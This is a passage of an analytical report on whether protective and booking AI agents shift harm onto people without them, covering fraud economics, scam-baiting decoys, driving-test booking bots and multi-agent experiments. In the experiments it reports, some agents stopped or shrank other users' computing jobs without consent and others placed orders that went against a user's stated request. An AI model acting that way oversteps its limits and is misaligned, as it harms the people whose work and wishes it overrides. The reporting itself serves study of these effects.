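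At 95% coverage, the risk for the remaining 50 people could be anywhere from 14% to 81%, or lower than before if fraudsters give up. Whether they give up depends on whether attacking unprotected people is still profitable. Suppose a fraudster spends $2 on each call to find out whether someone has an agent. If the person doesn't, he spends another $30 on the fraud and earns $50 on average, which leaves $20 to cover the calls. At 50% coverage, he makes two calls for each unprotected person he finds, so he spends $4 on calls and still profits. At 95%, he makes 20 calls for $40 and loses money. He would stop at about 90% coverage, and people without an agent would then be safer from him than before anyone had one.

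If software makes the calls for 10 cents each, those 20 calls cost only $2, and he can keep going until coverage reaches 99.5%. A list of people without agents would help him just as much, the way the badge on a Kia helped car thieves. High coverage could therefore protect the last unprotected people from frauds where finding victims takes a lot of effort, but leave them very exposed to other frauds.

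Agents could also pass through the middle range of coverage much faster than steering locks did. Morgan and colleagues describe a lock that Apple added to the iPhone's operating system in 2013, which made stolen phones harder to use. Almost 80% of iPhones had the new software within three months. Recorded thefts from the person in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year before, but fell by 24% in the year after. A phone maker that turned on fraud protection by default could raise coverage just as quickly, so unprotected people would spend less time at the levels where the most harm moves to them. But the protection wouldn't reach phones too old to run the software, much as Hyundai and Kia's update didn't reach cars without alarms.

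## Fraud and hacking when attacks are cheap

A car thief stopped by a lock can steal another car, but a fraudster whose program already texts every phone in a country has no one new to target.

### Which part of a fraud is scarce

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each person. With a scalable attack "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Consumer Reports found that nine in ten Americans have encountered a cyber scam, according to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*, so mass attacks may already reach nearly everyone in the United States.

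A long confidence fraud takes far more work. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a scammer who waited five days before asking his target to move to another messaging platform. He then casually mentioned an investment, and later tried to collect money through a fake app or website. If a person did this by hand, protecting one target would free the scammer to spend days of labour on another target.

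Many frauds begin with a message that costs almost nothing to send, followed by a long correspondence with each person who replies. The familiar email about a fortune stuck in West Africa works this way. An agent that deletes the first email deprives the fraudster of a possible victim but wastes none of his working time. If he has more replies than he can handle, he answers somebody else, and the harm moves to that person. If he has time to spare, he just earns less. An agent that steps in after a week of emails, right before the payment, also wastes a week of his work.

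Collecting the money takes effort too. Thieves can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules, whose bank accounts receive the stolen funds. If AI makes talking to victims almost effortless, the supply of mule accounts may become the limit on fraud. Displacement could then continue, because a mule account that one person doesn't pay into is still available to receive someone else's payment.

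### When an attack pays

A fraudster profits from attacking a group if the share who would pay, multiplied by what each pays, exceeds the cost per target. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives an equivalent rule. If v is the share who would pay, C the cost of an attempt and G the profit from a successful one, attacking everyone is profitable when v > C/(G + C). If 1% would pay, the profit from a successful attempt must be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

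Suppose 2% of people would pay a fraudster $1,000, and approaching each person costs him $15. Each attempt brings in $20 on average, so the fraud is profitable. If 40% of people have agents that he can't detect and that always stop the fraud, the share who would pay falls to 1.2% and the average return to $12. He then stops altogether, which also protects the 60% without agents. Any hidden coverage above 25% would have the same effect. If he can see who has an agent, he skips those people and still takes in an average of $20 per attempt from the rest.

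If AI cuts his cost to $1, the attack stays profitable until the share falls to 0.1%, and hidden agents would have to cover 95% of people to stop him. The table applies these figures to 100,000 people, 40,000 of whom get agents. It assumes that the $15 fraud has only enough staff for 30,000 attempts, while the $1 fraud reaches everyone.

| Cost per attempt | Protection | Frauds among the protected | Frauds among the unprotected | Displacement ratio |
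|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Visible | 240 → 0 | 360 → 600 | 1 |
| $15 | Hidden | 240 → 0 | 360 → 0 | −1.5 |
| $1 | Visible | 800 → 0 | 1,200 → 1,200 | 0 |
| $1 | Hidden | 800 → 0 | 1,200 → 1,200 | 0 |

When attacks are cheap, agents neither push harm onto unprotected people nor reduce the harm those people suffer, and it no longer matters much whether fraudsters can see the agents. But the $1 fraud can reach every unprotected person, so it cheats 1,200 of them, twice as many as the $15 fraud does in its worst case.

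High costs may explain why many possible attacks never happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley give the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. That was a reasonable assumption in 2011, but AI that can search people's public posts could make finding the names much cheaper.

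### How fraudsters choose whom to pursue

A fraudster can also attack only the people who look most promising. Herley treats this as a problem of false positives, meaning people who take up the fraudster's time and then don't pay. In one of his examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs, and the fraudster can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If 10% of people would pay, his most profitable strategy is to attack 82% of them, along with 18% of everybody else. If only 1% would pay, his most profitable strategy is to attack just 34% of them. The number of victims therefore falls 24-fold when the number of people who would pay falls tenfold.

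Hidden agents covering 90% of people would produce the same tenfold fall in potential victims, provided that having an agent did not change how promising a person looked to attackers. By Herley's figures, the risk to those who would still pay would drop from 82% to 34%. He says the least protected get a free ride as long as they are too few to make the attack profitable. The effect is strongest when victims are already rare, and in some of his cases a tenfold fall in their number cuts successful attacks a thousandfold.

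This also explains the odd wording of the emails. Of those collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Most readers recognise the story and delete the email. Herley argues that this suits the scammer, who wants replies only from people gullible enough to go through with a payment. Scepticism therefore works like visible protection, since the scammer spends no time on people who don't reply.

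If AI can handle the correspondence for almost nothing, a scammer no longer needs to put sceptical people off. He can write a more believable first email and talk to everyone who answers, including people who would never have replied to the old one. This is an inference from Herley's model. The available figures are little help in measuring how much AI has changed fraud. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports that the FBI has received more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI, but many victims can't know whether a machine wrote to them.

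### Security that also protects contacts

Hacking one person can harm others. A fraudster who takes over a Facebook account can pose as the owner and tell the owner's friends that he is stranded in London and needs money. An agent that prevents the takeover also protects those friends.

*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) models an infection that spreads between connected people. Each person pays for a level of security between 0 and 1, which is their chance of being immune. Immune people neither catch the infection nor pass it on. Earlier researchers generally assumed that people buy too little security because they ignore the benefit to their contacts. The paper shows that this is true when the infection starts at random, everyone has a similar place in the network and everyone chooses the same level of security.

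It can be wrong when some people have many more contacts than others. In one example, a person at the centre is connected to four others, who aren't connected to each other. The four can each choose full security (1) while the central person chooses only 0.2, and nobody gains by changing alone. An infection can start only at the centre, so the expected number of infections is 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.16. The best arrangement for the group is the reverse, with full security at the centre and 0.2 for everyone else. Expected infections rise to 0.64, but the infection can't spread, and four people save most of what they were spending. The group's total loss from infections and security spending falls from 1.44 to 1.04, where 1 is the harm from one infection.

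If the attacker can see everyone's security and choose where to start, security also diverts attacks to others, as it does in Shavell's model of burglary. In an example with two connected people, each chooses a security level of 0.66, although 0.63 would be better for both. People overspend only if the attacker can target weak victims cheaply. If precise targeting costs too much, his attacks are close to random and people spend too little.

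de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, reach a similar result for people who share sensitive information. Random attacks always lead to too little security in their model. Targeted attacks lead to too much when people have few links or seldom share information, and to too little when they share more.

Benefits to contacts can offset displacement. Suppose agents prevent ten account takeovers, but attackers then take over four accounts belonging to people without agents. If each takeover leads on average to half a fraud against a contact, the number of those frauds falls from five to two. If the contacts have no agents, the unprotected suffer four more takeovers but three fewer frauds. If all these crimes are equally harmful, the displacement ratio is 0.1, while counting only takeovers would give 0.4.

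### Chip cards

Payment card data show what happens when protection blocks one method of fraud. The chip in a card generates a new code for each purchase, which makes the card very hard to copy, but it doesn't prevent a thief from using a stolen card number on a website. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the fraud rate on remote payments rose sharply in many countries right after they introduced chips in the 2000s. Australia and France later reduced the rate with stronger identity checks and real-time monitoring.

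Card fraud losses in Britain rose from £365.2 million in 2010 to £566 million in 2017, when remote fraud made up 72% of the total, according to the Atlanta Fed (2019). Card spending also grew, and fraud stayed between about 6p and 8p per £100 spent, so the larger losses do not mean that each payment had become much riskier.

American card companies moved to chips in 2015, and remote fraud did not surge afterward. On the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, it rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It then rose by less than two cents over the next two years and by slightly more than two cents over the following two. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) found that disputed remote payments increased for some kinds of merchants but not overall,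 though its data probably underrepresented the riskier networks.

Hayashi offers two explanations. American companies already had fairly good defences against remote fraud by 2015, and fraudsters had little reason to switch to it because in-person fraud was still easy. Chip cards kept their magnetic stripes, and the big networks did not require a PIN. The Kansas City Fed's companion briefing shows that in-person fraud on those networks rose from 10.1 cents per $100 in 2017 to 14.9 cents in 2021.

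On smaller debit networks, where customers usually enter a PIN, in-person fraud fell from 6.5 cents to 3.7 cents over the same years. The remote fraud rate on these networks also fell between 2017 and 2019, so protection that worked in shops did not visibly push fraud online. But fraudsters could have moved to the larger networks, which handled about 20 times as much remote spending.

The switch to chip cards also shifted losses without any fraudster changing targets. New rules made shops liable for some in-person fraud if they had no chip terminal. By 2021, merchants on the big networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud and card issuers 4.3 cents, although issuers had borne more of it before. A protective agent could shift losses in the same way if a bank refused to refund customers who ignored the agent's warnings.

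### Locks on stolen phones

After Apple introduced a lock for stolen iPhones in 2013, thieves could steal other brands instead, because they can often tell a phone's brand at a glance. In the following year, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to Fortune's *Those kill switches on smartphones are working* (2015). 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* reports smaller falls of 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and a rise of 32% in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney suggested that thieves still stole iPhones because older ones did not lock by default and locked ones might sell for parts.

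The best sign of displacement comes from New York, where iPhone thefts fell by 17% in the first five months of 2014 while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 51%. Samsung introduced its own anti-theft lock that April. The figures, which MacSurfer cites, come from a coalition of officials who were campaigning for such locks.

Percentages alone don't show how many thefts moved. If thieves had been taking three iPhones for every Samsung, the extra Samsung thefts would equal the iPhone thefts prevented, for a displacement ratio of 1. If they had been taking ten, the ratio would be 0.3. Some of the rise in Samsung thefts may also have had another cause, such as more people carrying Samsung phones. Still, displacement theory predicts a shift in this direction when thieves have limited time and can see which targets are protected.

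### Fraud losses and scam detectors

Reported fraud losses are still growing. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites $15.9 billion in losses that American consumers reported to the Federal Trade Commission for 2025, up from about $12 billion the year before. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, up 26%, and received more than a million complaints for the first time. Many victims never report fraud, and the commission estimated that the true cost to consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

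These totals don't separate people with protective agents from people without them, so we can't tell from them whether agents prevent fraud or move it to people who have none. The totals could also rise for several reasons: fraudsters may make more attempts, succeed more often or take more from each victim, or more victims may report it.

PYMNTS's *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports that scams, in which a criminal persuades people to send the money themselves, account for a growing share of fraud losses. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks behind Zelle, an American payment service, reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023, compared with 38% for customers whose accounts someone else had used without permission. If better account security pushes criminals towards scams, victims will bear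 a larger share of the losses.

Scam detectors are meant to stop that persuasion, but high accuracy can be misleading when most calls are honest. Suppose five calls in 1,000 are scams. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest calls will give about 4.5 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so roughly two warnings in three are wrong. Herley notes that frequent false alarms have taught people to ignore security warnings. False alarms can also harm honest callers when a principal hangs up on them.

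A phone maker could learn how detectors affect people without one by switching detection on in randomly chosen regions and measuring losses among people there who don't have it. This would work best for frauds that stay within a region, because a fraudster who calls numbers all over the country might spread the displaced harm too thinly to measure.

### Decoys that waste fraudsters' time

Decoys, such as O2's Daisy, are AI systems that pose as victims. Herley suggested in 2012 that plausible but worthless targets could do fraudsters serious damage. Decoys lower the share of a fraudster's contacts who would pay, just as hidden protection does.

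*Send to which account?* tested decoys on real email scammers for five months. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used and got answers from 1,285. Those conversations lasted 10.6 days and 13.4 messages on average. In about 32% of them, or roughly 400, the scammer disclosed information such as the account where he wanted the money sent. A person had to review every reply before it went out. The trial measured replies and disclosures, but not whether anyone lost less money.

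Satyam and colleagues simulated what would happen if scammers knew that decoys were common. Their scammer starts each conversation with a guess about whether he has reached a victim, updates it after each reply, and decides whether to continue. On average he loses money once about 55–60% of his contacts are decoys. The break-even rule gives a similar answer. When 30% of contacts are decoys, he gains 53 points from an average victim and loses 32 to an average decoy. If those averages stayed the same, he would break even when 53/(53 + 32), or 62%, of his contacts were decoys.

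That is a share of the people he talks to, not of the population. If 10 million emails bring 1,000 real replies, about 1,200 to 1,500 decoy replies would make his average conversation unprofitable. Until he quits, though, decoys do little for the victims he reaches, who still pay about half the time in most of the simulations.

Decoys deter scammers less when conversations cost less. When the scammer's cost per message fell to a quarter of the original level or lower, he stopped abandoning conversations. At an eighth, his average profit had risen by more than a third. But he also stayed longer with decoys, and the share of decoy conversations in which he disclosed information rose from 22% to 32%. Against AI scammers, decoys may therefore be more useful for finding accounts than for wasting time.

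Satyam and colleagues also conclude that decoys come out ahead if both sides improve at the same pace, but their figures do not quite support this. On the path they call equal, the decoys' skill at imitating victims rises from 0 to 0.75, while the scammers' skill at spotting them rises only to 0.5. The decoys collect more account details along that path, but the scammers' profit also rises somewhat, which Satyam and colleagues attribute to longer conversations.

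A protective agent could also act as a decoy by keeping a fraudster talking instead of hanging up. Suppose a fraudster works 40 hours a week, a full conversation takes an hour, and one person in ten pays. He cheats four people a week, two in each half of the group he calls. Then one half gets agents. If the agents hang up after a minute, he has time for about 39 unprotected people instead of 20 and cheats nearly four of them, so almost all the prevented fraud moves to the unprotected half. If the agents keep him on the line for the full hour, he still reaches only 20 unprotected people and cheats two, so no harm moves and his income halves. Keeping the caller on the line would make little difference if the caller were an AI that could hold thousands of conversations at once.

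### Sharing what agents learn

Sharing information about mule accounts could disrupt even automated fraud. The operators of the system in *Send to which account?* passed what they learned to the authorities and to banks, including through FS-ISAC, which financial firms use to share warnings. A bank that freezes a mule account protects everyone who would have paid into it, whether or not they have an agent. Suppose an account normally receives ten payments before its bank closes it. A warning after the fourth could prevent the other six, if the fraudster has no spare account.

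The benefit depends on how quickly fraudsters can replace accounts. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, the scammer starts with 50 accounts and can't get more, so every campaign ends when decoys have exposed them all. Real gangs can recruit new mules, so the warnings are less decisive, but recruiting still costs them money. Spreading the same number of decoys across eight times as many contacts let the simulated scammer hold almost four times as many conversations, most of them with real victims, before his accounts ran out.

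Freezing accounts can also harm people who did not know they were helping a criminal. Gangs recruit some money mules through fake job offers and romance scams, and these people may lose access to their own money when a stranger's agent reports their account.

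## Agents that compete for the same limited supply

Protection against fraud helps everyone when it makes fraudsters give up, but there is no attacker to discourage when people compete for appointments, road space or a shared budget. An agent that gets its principal an early appointment reduces total harm only if the slot would otherwise have stayed empty or the principal needed it more than the person who would have had it.

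### Moving a loss or wasting the supply

Suppose 100 learner drivers want 50 early driving tests, and each has an even chance of getting one. Then 25 of them get agents that always book first. Those 25 are sure of a test, while the other 75 compete for the remaining 25 tests, so each has a one-in-three chance. Together, the learners with agents gain 12.5 tests on average, and the others lose 12.5. If every test is worth the same, the displacement ratio is 1.

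| Learners with agents | Chance of an early test with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 25 | 100% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% |
| 75 | 67% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | – |

Car theft fell once most cars had immobilisers, but the number of driving tests stays the same however many learners use agents. When every learner has an agent, they are back to having an equal chance of getting a test, and each may also have to pay for a subscription.

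The ratio can be lower or higher than 1. If agents only pick up late cancellations that nobody else would have noticed, their principals gain and no one loses, so the ratio is 0. But if the 25 agents also reserve spare tests and ten of these go to waste, only 15 tests are left for the other 75 learners. Those learners lose 22.5 tests while the learners with agents still gain 12.5, so the ratio is 1.8.

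Roads differ from appointments because a driver who finds one road crowded can take another. Choosing a road is a congestion game, meaning that the value of each choice depends on how many others make it. If agents all send their users down one road, people without agents may have a faster trip on another.

### Booking bots for British driving tests

Driving tests in Great Britain are an example of how bots that book automatically can affect a scarce supply. These bots may have been much simpler than AI agents, so applying the lessons to agents is an inference.

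The average wait for a driving test rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). Bots did not cause the underlying shortage. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million of them. Demand then grew, and by September 2025 the DVSA had only 83 more examiners than in February 2021, although it aimed to add 400.

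Two kinds of business used bots. Cancellation checkers looked for an earlier test for a particular learner, much as a protective agent would. Resellers booked tests under learners' licence numbers, sometimes without the learners' knowledge, and resold the bookings. Some people paid up to £500 for a test that officially cost £62 on weekdays.

When the government asked the public for evidence, 31% of respondents said they had used a reseller. DVSA's *Driving test booking service consultation publishing the outcome and next steps* (2025) reports that 25% of learners had used any outside service or app. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

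Bots booked driving tests as soon as they appeared. Their traffic also made the booking site unstable at busy times, so people without bots had trouble even searching for a test. Requests to the site rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day a year later. The DVSA added defences, but bot developers got round one important measure within a day.

Learners also reacted to the shortage in ways that made it worse. Some booked a test before their first lesson. Others took any free slot in the country and planned to move their test later, which kept local learners from booking that slot in the meantime. People with tests booked in Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived 133 kilometres away on average, though some of them may have been students there. Nobody knows how many tests the bots wasted or how many cancelled tests they filled, because the DVSA could not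 tell bots' bookings from people's or trace whether anyone had rebooked a cancelled slot. The displacement ratio could therefore be above or below 1.

The government responded by restricting who can book tests and how learners can change them. Since 31 March 2026 learners have been able to change a booking only twice, down from six times, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). Since 12 May it has been illegal for anyone except the learner to book a test, and since 9 June learners have been able to move a test only to one of the three nearest centres. DVSA's *Update on the changes to the booking service* reports that the agency had suspended 3,605 accounts by that date.

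The ban covers cancellation checkers as well as resellers. It removes an advantage for learners who could pay for a checker, but also a source of help for those who find the site hard to use.

Waits have since fallen. Jervis (2026), in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, reports that examiners carried out about 2.16 million tests in a year, up from 1.84 million in 2024–25. That increase could explain much of the improvement. The DVSA (2026), in *Listening learning changing my first update to driving instructors*, says the new rules are starting to help, alongside recruitment and overtime. The AA (2026), in *Changes to driving test booking system May 2026*, doubts that the rules will end long waits unless the DVSA recruits and keeps more examiners.

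The booking system still rewards constant searching. DVSA's *Driving test appointments* explains that most centres have no waiting list, so a cancelled test goes to whoever finds it first. The DVSA limits how often anyone can search, which reduces the advantage of a program that searches constantly. A waiting list would reduce it more, because the next free test would go to the learner at the front, no matter how fast others searched.

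### When agents crowd together and people benefit

In the driving-test case, automation helped the people who used it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found the opposite in a congestion game with two identical roads (*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*). A trip on either road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers choose it. Every trip therefore takes 60 minutes if drivers split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road.

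Fifty agents, all running the same small GPT model, chose between two roads over 60 rounds. When a daily message told them which road had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch. The average trip rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents used the same road. In a sample of the agents' stated reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

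With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched to the emptier road would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Few switched, even when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning split almost evenly between the roads and averaged 62 minutes.

The researchers then mixed people and agents on the same roads. They told the people that some of the drivers were AI, but not how many.

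| Agents among 20 drivers | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Overall average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

In groups with 15 agents and five people, the people gradually learned to use the road that the agents avoided. About 62% of them took it in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They did this without knowing how many agents they faced. When agents made up a quarter of the drivers, people guessed on average that the share was 63%.

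Compared with a group of 20 people, the 15 agents spent a combined 276 more minutes on the road each round, and the five people spent a combined 92 fewer. Other drivers therefore gained a third of the time the agents lost, and the rest benefited no one. This comparison is rough because the all-human groups played at a different time. The displacement ratio does not describe this case well because it assumes that an agent spares its principal some harm.

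The agents had no real principals. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes to trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original GPT model reasoned before answering, trips took 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But reasoning did not always prevent crowding, since the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even without a warning.

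Giving the agents different information shortened trips. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes when every agent saw only the previous day's travel times, 95 minutes when every agent got the tip and warning instead, and 65 minutes when only five agents did.

### Capacity that agents leave idle

Agents can also crowd together when all they share is correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. One server failed and then recovered. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and all nine agents saw the same evidence that the failed server was working again. The recovered server could finish six jobs, and the other could finish two.

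The group could therefore have finished eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents that answered chose the recovered server, so they finished about six jobs and left the other server idle. Each of these agents had a 6/9 chance of success, but any one of them could have guaranteed success by choosing the other server. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished only 4.9 jobs on average.

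Identical agents with identical information tend to choose alike. If each had independently picked the recovered server with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. Giving every agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, produced a similar spread in two models. GPT-6.1 Sol agents then finished 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini agents 7.25 instead of 5. When all the Sol agents in a group got the same number, they finished only 5.1 jobs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents crowded the recovered server whatever number they got. In an earlier test, telling Haiku and GPT-6 Luna agents how many competitors they had did not solve the problem either.

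Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. If n jobs remain with h rounds to go, and the servers can finish a and b jobs per round, the loss when everyone chooses the first server is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

In the main test, this difference is min{9, 8} − min{9, 6} = 2 jobs. With a second round, it is min{9, 16} − min{9, 12} = 0, because the recovered server can finish the remaining three jobs. Crowding therefore matters most when time is short and demand exceeds the favourite option's capacity.

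In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) also found that the result depends on scarcity. Seven agents, running on very small language models that could fit inside a device, repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource that could serve only some of them. In the simplest version, each agent tried at random with probability C/N, the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. In more sophisticated versions, the agents ran different models, adjusted to past results and sometimes formed groups.

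When capacity per agent (C/N) was below about 0.5, the simple agents overloaded the resource least. Above that, the sophisticated agents overloaded it least. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations would benefit from varied models that learn.

That advice may be too strong. The simple agents' odds make average demand equal to capacity from the start, and this advantage has little to do with being simple. Overload is also an incomplete measure because it ignores idle capacity. When there was room for more than four agents, the ones that formed groups still sent only three or four on average.

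Johnson also reports that some agents had high win rates while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful type won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 92%. Staying away from an overloaded resource also counted as a win, so most of these wins brought the agents no service.

### One agent for each person or one for everyone

A group can also waste a shared supply because nobody decides whose needs come first. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models across 77 scenarios in four simulated environments. They compared the results when each user had a separate agent and when one agent, the coordinator, served all the users. Every user had an agent, so the study measures losses to the group, not harm to people without agents.

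In one environment, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, a team whose agents could message each other scored 30%, and a team without messages scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

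Larger teams did worse, partly because they spent money on jobs that never finished. Many agents also never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group could gain even as some users lost their work.

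Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved the teams at every size. It helped even when it could only give advice. Teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when the lead was told to rank jobs by value. Clear priorities also helped when users' software changes competed for places in a release. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value in that setting, and the coordinator achieved 92%. With a lead, a shared priority order and an early decision to drop the last change, the teams reached 97%.

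The clinic scenarios come closest to a case where one person displaces another. The calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Agents succeeded only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one. Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinator did both in 84.3%.

Missing information explains only part of the gap. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

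Three instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%: insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. That was higher than the coordinator's rate, but the coordinator had worked without those instructions. The yes-or-no score also shows little about how much longer routine patients had to wait.

In the remaining environment, personal assistants arranged a shared meal, booking or trip for groups of up to 16. One user had a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, agents made at least one change that went against it, such as removing an item the user had asked for.

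Poor timing seems to have caused many of these failures. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in roughly a third to a half of runs it placed the order before the message reached its working context. Letting only a lead place the order worked no better than repeating the run. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked well. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with this block and 46% without it.

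Most of these remedies require someone with the power to impose them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs, systems with agreed common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A clinic can set rules for every agent that uses its calendar, but nobody can appoint a coordinator for strangers' agents on the open internet. Even where a coordinator exists, it helps people without agents only if it also serves those who phone or turn up in person.

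### What decides who loses

People without agents lose out when something only one person can have, such as a driving test appointment, goes to whoever is fastest or most persistent. Their losses grow as more of their rivals get agents, and they may end up with nothing if people with agents can use the whole supply.

People without agents can gain when agents crowd into one option and leave another open. But they must be able to reach the other option and notice that it is better, and noticing took the drivers in the road experiment several rounds. Agents must also make up a large share of the users. With five agents among 20 drivers, people saved almost no time.

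Everyone can lose when agents waste a supply that has no substitute. If a researcher without an agent had shared the computing budget in *Worse Together*, she too would have lost the money spent on other users' unfinished jobs. Similarly, a booking site can slow down for all its visitors when bots keep searching it.

Suppliers of agents have more reason to fix some of these problems than others. Crowding hurts their own customers, so they are likely to look for ways to spread agents out. People who had benefited from the empty road would then lose their advantage. But suppliers have little reason to stop an agent from taking the last appointment, because that is what the customer wants. Protecting people without agents therefore falls mainly to whoever runs the booking system.

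## Prices and bargains when only some buyers have agents

Only one learner can take a given driving test, but a shop can offer the same low price to any number of customers. An agent that finds its principal a better deal may therefore cost other buyers nothing, though it could also lower or raise the prices they pay.

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys economic models of markets where only some buyers are careful. In some of these markets, careful buyers force sellers to offer everyone better prices, which Armstrong calls a search externality. In others, careless buyers pay charges that careful ones avoid, and the money funds low headline prices for everyone, which he calls a ripoff externality. Applying these models to AI agents is an inference that treats everyone with an agent as careful and everyone else as careless, although many people compare prices well without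 help.

### Markets where careful buyers protect the rest

Suppose several shops sell the same product. Careful buyers know every price and go to the cheapest shop, while careless buyers pick a shop at random. If all buyers were careless, every shop would charge as much as they were willing to pay. If all were careful, competition would push the price down to cost. With some buyers of each kind, a shop can set a low price to win the careful ones or a high price to earn more from the careless ones who walk in. Shops keep varying their prices because rivals could slightly undercut any fixed price. As the share of careful buyers grows, low prices become more attractive to shops, so careless buyers come across them more often.

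The table applies Armstrong's equations to two shops selling a product that costs them nothing to supply and is worth $100 to every buyer.

| Share of buyers with agents | Average price with an agent | Average price without one | Average price overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | $87 | $90 | $90 |
| 40% | $55 | $64 | $60 |
| 60% | $36 | $46 | $40 |
| 90% | $9 | $16 | $10 |

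When 40 of every 100 buyers have agents, those 40 save a total of about $1,800 and the other 60 save a total of about $2,200. The displacement ratio is −1.2, and all the savings come out of the shops' profits.

When more shops compete, careful buyers can end up paying less while careless ones pay more. A shop with many rivals has little chance of being the cheapest, so it concentrates on customers who don't compare prices.

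Capping prices can also raise what buyers pay. In one of Armstrong's examples, comparing two shops' prices costs a buyer the equivalent of $5. About 95% of buyers do it, and each buyer spends about $10 in total. If the government then caps the price at $25, comparing no longer saves enough to be worth $5, so everyone stops and both shops charge $25. Cheap agents would make this less likely. Under the same cap, comparing could still save a buyer more than $2, so an agent that did it for $1 would be worth using.

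### Markets where careless buyers pay for the bargains

In Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), sellers advertise a low price and hide the cost of extras. The model has three steps:

1. Hotels set prices for rooms and for extras such as parking, and decide whether to advertise the price of the extras.
2. Guests choose a hotel. Careless guests look only at the room price. Careful guests expect hidden charges to be high and plan around them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that they would have to park.
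3. Guests who made no such plans pay for the extras.

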